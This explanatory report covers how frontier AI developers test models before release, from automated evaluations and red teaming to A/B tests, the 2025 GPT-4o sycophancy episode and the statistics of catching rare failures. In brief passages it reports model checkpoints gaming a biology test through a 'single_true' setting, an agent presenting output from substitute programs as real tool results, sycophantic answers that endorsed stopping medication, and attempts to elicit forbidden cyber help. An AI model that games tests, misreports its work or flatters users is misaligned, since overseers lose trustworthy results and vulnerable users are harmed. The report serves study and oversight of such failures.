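# Testing frontier AI models with small groups before release, and why the results are not independently verified

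## What happens between a finished model and its release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable and Google's Gemini are examples. People use them to answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier only while its performance stays within about a year of the best on a broad set of capability tests.

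Deployment means making a model available to users, either publicly, to customers, or internally, within the developer. Internal deployment can begin earlier. A finished candidate model goes through a test phase before its public release, with both automated tests and human testers. The testers include the developer's own staff, outside specialists, and a test group, which is a limited set of users or customers who get the model before everyone else.

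### Why behaviour has to be discovered

A developer has to observe a frontier model to learn how it behaves, because nobody specifies that behaviour line by line. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a very large body of data and trains it further on examples of good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt, the company scores the responses with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts, but the model's behaviour in a given conversation results from all of them together. OpenAI's early assessment of an April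 2025 update to GPT-4o was that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model flatter its users.

Capability is no easier to predict, because it depends on the model's harness, meaning the tools, instructions, memory and computing budget that testers give it. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound, and warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out behaviour that neither its own testers nor its outside partners saw. A high score on a test of a dangerous skill is more informative than a low one, which may only mean that testers didn't prompt the model in the right way.

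The version of a model that people test may also differ from the one released. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. They also add safeguards, which are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from causing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the general public, while Mythos has looser ones in some fields and goes to vetted users. During training there was also a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic took its published results from the final checkpoints unless it noted otherwise, but outside evaluators tested various iterations. Their results apply to the released product only to the extent that the version they tested resembles it.

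### The steps of a release

The procedures that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say they follow are similar enough that the steps can be put in a rough order, though practice differs between companies and steps overlap.

Automated tests usually come first. The developer's staff run the model through large sets of questions and tasks in mathematics, coding, conversation and other areas, and compare the scores with those of earlier models. For severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, they look for scores above a level set in advance. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, simple comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer study of a model near a worrying threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise concerns.

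The scores need interpretation. One of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions, and a score of 80% suggests expert skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%. In another test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Staff who read the transcripts found that some intermediate checkpoints had worked out the number from a setting on the test computer whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test. Only the developer sees the full results at this stage, and it later publishes a selection.

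Next, or at the same time, staff use the model informally in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers talk with each candidate and judge whether it feels helpful, respectful and in line with the company's written statement of intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that this involves taste. The sessions are meant to catch what the scored tests miss, and staff pass their impressions to colleagues preparing the launch.

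Safety tests check whether a model does harm or helps others do it. Some are "blocking", meaning a bad result can stop a launch. In May 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently inventing false facts) more to track progress, but promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block launches in future. For Astra, it ran blocking tests of the model's behaviour even before staff could use it, then restricted internal access for an initial period.

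Test results at this stage can change the schedule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That made Astra the first model to reach the company's "Critical" category for cyber risk. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. In a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra then refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

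In a stress test, usually called red teaming in AI, people or automated attackers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Developers use their own employees and hire outsiders. One Google team completed more than 350 such exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The developer receives the findings and can fix the weakness, then try the same attack again.

Outside specialists do other work in this period. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations, in which an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early checkpoint, and reviews of OpenAI's methods. It also describes sessions in which subject experts try the model on realistic tasks from their field and fill in surveys about how useful it was. The specialists sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they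 write before publication.

The developer then tries the model with a limited group. At OpenAI this is often an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old. OpenAI starts the test once it has run its safety checks and believes the new version is an improvement. It looks at combined data on thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, while each participant sees only their own conversations. Other trials involve invited customers or trusted partners. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when early signs point to minimal risk, developers may start such limited deployments while their own assessments are still running.

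A trial of this kind differs from a staged release such as Astra's. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra went to a limited set of organisations first and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. By then OpenAI had already decided to launch. Early users can still find faults at that point, and the company can respond, but their reactions come too late to inform the decision to launch.

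The developer decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend approval, more tests or stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders may accept or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, a launch review forum approves model releases. Anthropic considers outside testers' findings when it makes its launch decision. In none of these accounts do test scores automatically determine the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's finding on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold as "a holistic judgment" that considers the quality of the tests as well as their results.

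Most outsiders get their first proper look when the developer publishes its report on the model's tests and their results, called a system card or, at Google, a model card. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and the company says in it that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Developers sometimes correct a card after release. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it corrected the scores on a health test and recorded the change in a public log. It had set the test up wrongly, and the error stood for almost three weeks in a document that readers had few means of checking.

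### Testing, verifying and auditing

Brundage and colleagues usefully distinguish evaluation, verification, audit and assessment, terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Assessment is their general term for evaluation, verification or both.

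OpenAI evaluated Astra by putting the hostile requests to the model and counting the refusals, which gave the figure of 91.5%. To verify the figure, someone would need the requests, the scoring rules and the same checkpoint with the same safeguards, and would have to be free to report a different number. An auditor would also ask, for instance, how the company chose those requests, whether it ran other tests that went badly, and whether its managers followed their own rules when they approved the launch.

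First-party testing is done by the developer, and third-party testing by an outside organisation. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers know their systems from the inside but have a stake in the results, while outsiders may have no such stake but often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

Third-party work does not always verify a developer's claims. An outside laboratory that runs its own test on an early checkpoint adds a new measurement, but may not check any of the claims in the system card. Reviews of a developer's methods come closer to verification. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It then invited outside assessors to examine the methods and results. They recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and explained why it declined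 the rest. The assessors scrutinised a particular claim, but relied on experiments that OpenAI had run.

Members of a test group fit none of these roles well. They supply data and the developer evaluates it, though a trial with users can sound like independent scrutiny because they are outside the company. A person who presses thumbs down in an A/B test has not chosen what to measure, does not see the totals and is not checking any claim.

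### A phrase with no fixed meaning

The phrase "responsible pre-deployment test phase" describes all this activity, but no law or standard appears to define it, and there is no agreed minimum number of testers, days or tests. California and the European Union do place duties on developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet those duties.

Voluntary guidance also leaves much open. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, civil-society groups and academics, publishes *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which varies its advice by type of model and release and divides it into "baseline" and "recommended" practices. For specialised models with openly available weights, internal safety evaluation is a baseline practice, but consulting affected users is only recommended "where appropriate".

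Without agreed definitions, companies decide for themselves what terms like "pre-release testing" and "frontier" mean. In early April 2025 Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had gone through "pre-release testing", including "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The model was already out, and a week later Google had still published no model card. The statement may well have been accurate, but readers could not tell whether the testing had taken an afternoon or a month. The meaning of "frontier" is just as flexible. Fortune also reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report because, according to the company, it was "not a frontier model", so OpenAI's own classification determined how much the public would learn.

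Two developers can both truthfully say that they tested a model with users before release. One may have shown a near-final checkpoint to a few friendly customers and asked whether they liked it. The other may have run a long trial of the final version while specialists attacked it in parallel and managers were prepared to call off the launch. A reader who has only the announcement may not be able to tell which kind of test took place.

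## Small test groups and feedback forms

What a developer learns from a test group depends on who is in it and what the developer asks them. In their own accounts, companies describe five kinds of testers: staff, invited experts, early customers, volunteers and a random share of ordinary users.

### Who tries the model

Staff usually try a model first. At OpenAI they include the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and runs "vibe checks". For these checks, OpenAI wants people who have absorbed the Model Spec, its statement of intended behaviour. The testers can explore the model freely, but they are less free to tell the public what they find. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some had the company's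 approval to talk, while others would talk only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Developers choose invited experts for their knowledge of a field. OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to assess how useful GPT-5 would be for planning a violent attack, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Experts get a defined subject and specific questions. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements limit what its experts can publish.

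Early customers, sometimes called trusted testers or partners, use the model for their own work. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 of them before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* describes the rules for a preview two months later. OpenAI approached selected organisations that already had an account representative at the company, and there was no application or waiting list. Participants sent feedback to that representative, and each organisation's agreement with OpenAI governed what it could do with the model. Customers like these will notice if a model breaks a software project, but they are less likely to talk to it about personal matters such as a divorce.

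In May 2025 OpenAI proposed adding volunteer testers through an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users could give direct feedback before a launch. It did not explain how it would choose among the volunteers or whether they could talk publicly about what they saw. Volunteers are probably enthusiasts, who know the product well but may not use it as most people do.

In an A/B test, the company picks a small share of users to get the new version, ideally at random, so that they resemble the people who keep the old one. Users don't apply, and may not realise they are taking part. They can post their own conversations online, but they don't have the overall results to disclose.

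### Ways of collecting feedback

Users can respond most quickly by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. OpenAI often finds this feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wondered who regularly presses it and was not surprised that it was associated with answers designed to keep people engaged.

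In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The AI researcher John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, thinks it matters whether the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. He suspects that having the same person do both leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. For example, someone who has just shared their own business plan may not judge fairly whether it deserves praise.

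The results also depend on what testers are asked. In the GPT-5 exercise on violent attacks, the 25 specialists compared answers from GPT-5's reasoning version and an older model, o3, without knowing which was which. Asked which answer was safer, they chose GPT-5's 65% of the time. OpenAI attributed this partly to the amount of detail in the answers. Details that a police officer considers dangerous may be what the person asking wanted, so ordinary users comparing the same answers could easily prefer o3's.

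The company measures usage without asking users anything, by counting how often they come back and how much they use the product. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track this for ChatGPT, which was controversial inside a company that had until then cared mainly about impressive research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to things they find useful.

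Free-text comments let people raise issues the company hasn't thought of, but someone has to read and interpret them. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The senders were not complaining, but Altman forwarded the messages to colleagues as a possible sign of trouble that a count of satisfied customers would not have shown.

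### Asking biologists about novices

A structured survey is useful when a developer needs a judgement that ordinary users cannot give. OpenAI ran one for GPT-5 and one for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It wanted to know how far each could take a motivated novice towards making a biological weapon.

According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. OpenAI had removed this version's safeguards, so the experts were not there to break them, as red teamers would be. Some tasks called for knowledge, such as finding a laboratory protocol or working out why an experiment had failed. Others required the model to act, for instance by operating biological design software. The experts then filled in a survey in which they scored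 how well the model had done the tasks, gave a general assessment, judged how much it would help people with different levels of training, and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

The average success score was about 7.7 out of 10. The model came close to a specialist on questions of knowledge but did worse when it had to act, possibly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could save days of reading. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement. The model also got details wrong in ways that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

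OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for its "High" risk category as a precaution. It later did the same for GPT-5. The survey was one of several inputs.

The scores are experts' informed guesses about other people. No novices took part in the survey, and an expert with twenty years in a laboratory may have forgotten what beginners get stuck on. The average score is also hard to compare between models if each panel tries different tasks. The experts' detailed comments are probably more useful, because OpenAI could use them to see where the model had given concrete, step-by-step help and where it had only produced a summary.

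### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user testing involved GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness five times in a year. For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training, trying to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things.

One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did. According to Lambert, training a model on several rewards will optimize whichever is simplest, and the predicted thumbs rating was probably too easy to raise.

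OpenAI narrowed the candidates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The automated test results also looked good. But the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches didn't include one for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

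The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. A model that had learned to win users' approval would do well on that test whether or not its answers had improved.

The Model Behavior team thought HH seemed off because it was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the specific problem before the launch.

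OpenAI decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users started complaining almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more worrying reports that the chatbot had endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication and insisted that another was a divine messenger. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, its standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

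OpenAI called the restored version, from late March, more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases, and it is impossible to tell from the reporting how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

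### Approval and safety

The A/B test correctly found that people liked HH. OpenAI mistakenly treated this as a sign that the model was fit to release.

Approval reflects how a person feels about an answer when they rate it, while safety depends on what the answer leads to, for that person or for others, perhaps much later. The two often go together because people dislike wrong or rude answers. But a user who says they have stopped taking their medication and is praised for it may well press thumbs up, and so may a criminal who receives working attack code. More questions on the form would not help much in either case, because the user has no complaint.

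Other harms go unreported because nobody asks about them. If OpenAI had asked the people in its A/B test whether the model agreed with them too readily, some might have said yes, as many users did after the launch. The company conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It could add a question about sycophancy, but only after somebody had thought of the problem.

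Research also suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions. Models trained to predict human preferences often rated a convincing answer that confirmed the misconception above a more accurate one that contradicted it.

Usage figures can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely or unwell people turn to a chatbot more, rather than because the chatbot makes them so. Either way, an increase in use, which a product team would count as success, could include people who were doing badly.

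The conflict appeared again, in reverse, with GPT-5. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and missed the old model. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year. An A/B test that measured only how much people liked each model might have favoured the less safe one.

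HH's good ratings may still have been partly deserved. Lambert raises the possibility that it was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An average over all users would hide such a pattern, because many small improvements can outweigh a few serious harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A small test group might include no such users.

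### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI published two explanations within days of the rollback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before deployment. In a longer, more specific account published on May 2, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and allow bad behaviour, including personality problems, to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would introduce the alpha phase "in some cases" and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

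The clearest change is in measurement. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Some improvement was to be expected, since OpenAI had trained for this directly. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is a much better use of an A/B test, because OpenAI looked at what the model had written instead of relying on whether people liked it.

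OpenAI later tested for other kinds of harm. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the share of unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65% to 80%. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users to catch problems that emerge only after many exchanges.

There is less evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch. OpenAI reported GPT-5's sycophancy results without giving a score at which it would have held the model back. It ran behaviour tests on GPT-6 Astra that could have blocked the launch, which suggests that at least part of the promise took effect. But OpenAI does not appear to have named any launch that it stopped because of a model's personality, and outsiders can't tell whether every model since then should have passed.

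There is little public evidence of the alpha phase. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* reported in September 2025 that a list of "Alpha models" had appeared briefly in ChatGPT, apparently by mistake. OpenAI's instructions for the GPT-5.6 preview also mention organisations that previously had "alpha access". Some alpha testing therefore took place, but there is no public sign of the opt-in phase for ordinary users that OpenAI described.

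OpenAI has been more open about at least some updates. When it changed ChatGPT's models in August 2026, it published a separate system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), on the same day. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had given only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The later cards contain many more figures, but OpenAI produced most of them itself.

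### What people find that fixed tests miss

In the GPT-4o case, ordinary users found within a weekend what the automated tests had missed. There were a great many of them, and they brought situations that no test-writer had included. OpenAI also concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. The argument for user testing is that it is better to find such problems with a small group than with 500 million people.

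Testers can also reveal a problem without meaning to. In 2024, early testers of a new OpenAI voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's concerns about the voice mode led to the MIT study. The voice turned out to make no difference, but OpenAI learned about its heaviest users. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months.

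Experts who work with a model by hand notice things that its scores may not show. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked ChatGPT agent to use a piece of biological design software. The agent couldn't install it, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's results. In another part of the testing, SecureBio's staff noticed that the agent's scores had dropped and that it had begun to answer after a single short step of reasoning, apparently because the product had changed. Someone who saw only the scores might have attributed the drop to weaker knowledge of biology.

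A developer can also turn complaints into permanent tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gathered conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors, and ran the new model on them. The new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but it made more claims per answer, so the share of answers with at least one error fell by only 3%.

### Restricted release

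Some developers have extended the early-customer method into a restricted release, in which only selected organisations can use a model for weeks or months. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

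The participants used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for this work. The company promised to share what it learned with the industry and, as InfoQ (2026) reported, to use the findings in future Claude releases. It also published a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as Anthropic's first for a model it had not made commercially available.

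Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers mainly to give defenders a head start, rather than to test the model, which it said had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction, partly because other models would probably catch up soon. Reddit commenters wondered whether the warnings were marketing.

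Still, a developer can learn more from a release like this than from a feedback form. The participants work on real systems for a long time, and others can check whether the software flaws they report exist. But the participants are all organisations with systems to defend, so they are unlikely to use the model as a criminal would and have little reason to ask it for personal advice.

The US government prompted two more restricted releases in June. Anthropic had taken Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol with about 20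 partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). O'Brien reported that the administration approved the customers, while OpenAI's instructions mention only that it told the government who was taking part. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

OpenAI also presented the preview as extra time for testing. It warned participants that safety checks might delay or block legitimate work in biology and cybersecurity, and asked for feedback. Business customers are well placed to report such problems because a wrongly blocked request delays their work. However, the preview covered only Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the API developers use to build its models into their own software. It excluded ChatGPT, so OpenAI could learn very little from it about how the model would respond to a lonely person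 who wanted to hear that they were right.

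## What a small test group can and cannot detect

A test group could miss a serious failure because it was small, even if it resembled the public perfectly. The chance of missing one is easy to calculate for a simple case, and the calculation also shows where real tests differ from that case.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a model fails in a certain way in a fraction p of conversations, and testers hold n independent conversations with it. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

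1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it occurs once on average, but testers still have a 37% chance of missing it. They need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

If testers see no failures in n conversations, they can calculate the failure rate p that would give only a 5% chance of that result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that.

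The table applies this to a service with a billion weekly users, each of whom has one conversation a week.

| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper bound if testers see no failure | People affected each week at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 1.5% | 15 million |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 100,000 |
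| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

A failure in 1 of 10,000 conversations would thus reach 100,000 people a week. The developer can probably accept that if the failure is a bad recipe, but not if the model encourages people to stop taking their medication.

### Why five users are enough for a website

Software designers often work with much smaller groups. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) advised testing a website on no more than five people at a time, because five would find about 85% of its usability problems, such as a confusing menu. This advice is based on *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which analysed 11 studies of user interfaces. Researchers watched people use the software in five of the studies, and evaluators inspected it in the other six.

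Their formula for the number of problems found is N(1 − (1 − L)^n), where N is the total number of problems, L is the chance that one tester reveals an average problem, and n is the number of testers. This is the detection formula above, multiplied by N. L averaged 31% across the studies, so by this formula five testers would find about 84% of the problems (1 − 0.69^5).

The share of problems that a group finds depends heavily on L, the average chance that one user finds a given problem. For an office suite with a spreadsheet and a word processor, L was only 12%, so five users would find about 47% of the problems. Fifteen people found 145 problems in that suite, but only one person encountered each of 76 of them, so there were probably more to find. If a failure affects 1 user in 10,000, five users have a 0.05% chance of finding it.

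MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* limits the five-user rule to the more obvious problems, which affect more than a third of users. The rule is good advice within that limit. Nielsen wanted designers to fix what the first five people found and then test again with another five, which works well when most problems are common. Nielsen and Landauer also cite research in which severe usability problems were easier to find than minor ones. In a frontier model, severe problems may be harder to find than minor ones, because the developer has already trained the model to avoid the most obvious dangerous answers, and those that remain are likely to be rare.

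### What the formula leaves out

The failure rate p depends on both the model and the tasks it is given. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability relative to the mix of tasks that users bring in practice. If testers bring a different mix, they measure a different p, and adding more testers of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting this sampling bias. A preview limited to business customers has this bias however many of them take part.

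A random sample of users would avoid that bias, but it could still be too small. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a random group of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including none of them.

The formula also requires independent conversations. If 100 people have ten conversations each, the test has 1,000 conversations but only 100 people's habits, problems and ways of asking. Failures that depend on the person will tend to appear repeatedly or not at all. Failures can also cluster by question. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the details of school mathematics problems and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors. Models that all scored above 99.9% still had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. The formula is even harder to apply to agents, which carry out long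 tasks with tools, because each step depends on the ones before.

Some harms take weeks to develop. A person may gradually come to rely on a chatbot, or to believe in a delusion that it keeps confirming, without any single answer looking alarming. A three-day trial can't detect this, however many people take part or how many conversations they have.

Nielsen and Landauer point out that finding a problem requires a user to run into it and the experimenter to notice it. If testers recognise only one in ten of the failures they encounter, they need about 300,000 conversations, rather than 30,000, for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. If nobody is looking for a failure, as with sycophancy in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, even a very large sample may not reveal it.

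Finally, some people try to make the model fail. They search for conversations where failure is likely instead of drawing them at random, and they can keep trying. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any tricks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

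Wording also matters, so a tester who tries only one version of a request can miss a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase requests, with no attempt to deceive. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 paraphrases.

OpenAI accounts for persistence in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra by using automated attackers that change their approach as the conversation goes on. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attackers' n attempts. The test measures resistance to attack, not how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. OpenAI also warns that scores on its deliberately difficult prompts don't estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

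### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each answer came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposes a way to do this. The researchers were concerned that a model might behave safely in a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information when handling billions of requests.

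For each test question, some researchers estimate the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. Two questions that the model refuses in a test may have very different probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, but a pass-or-fail score records both as passes.

As a set of questions grows, its worst case usually gets worse, and Jones and colleagues found that this happens in a fairly regular way. They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. The points lie roughly on a straight line. By extending the line, they can use 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 100,000.

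Researchers checked the forecasts by having a Claude model write questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

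To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence in most of their experiments, although a model could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they counted any answer containing a key term, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. They also assumed that later questions would resemble the test questions. Their method can therefore help when a test is too small, but not when it has the wrong people in it or when attackers change tactics after release.

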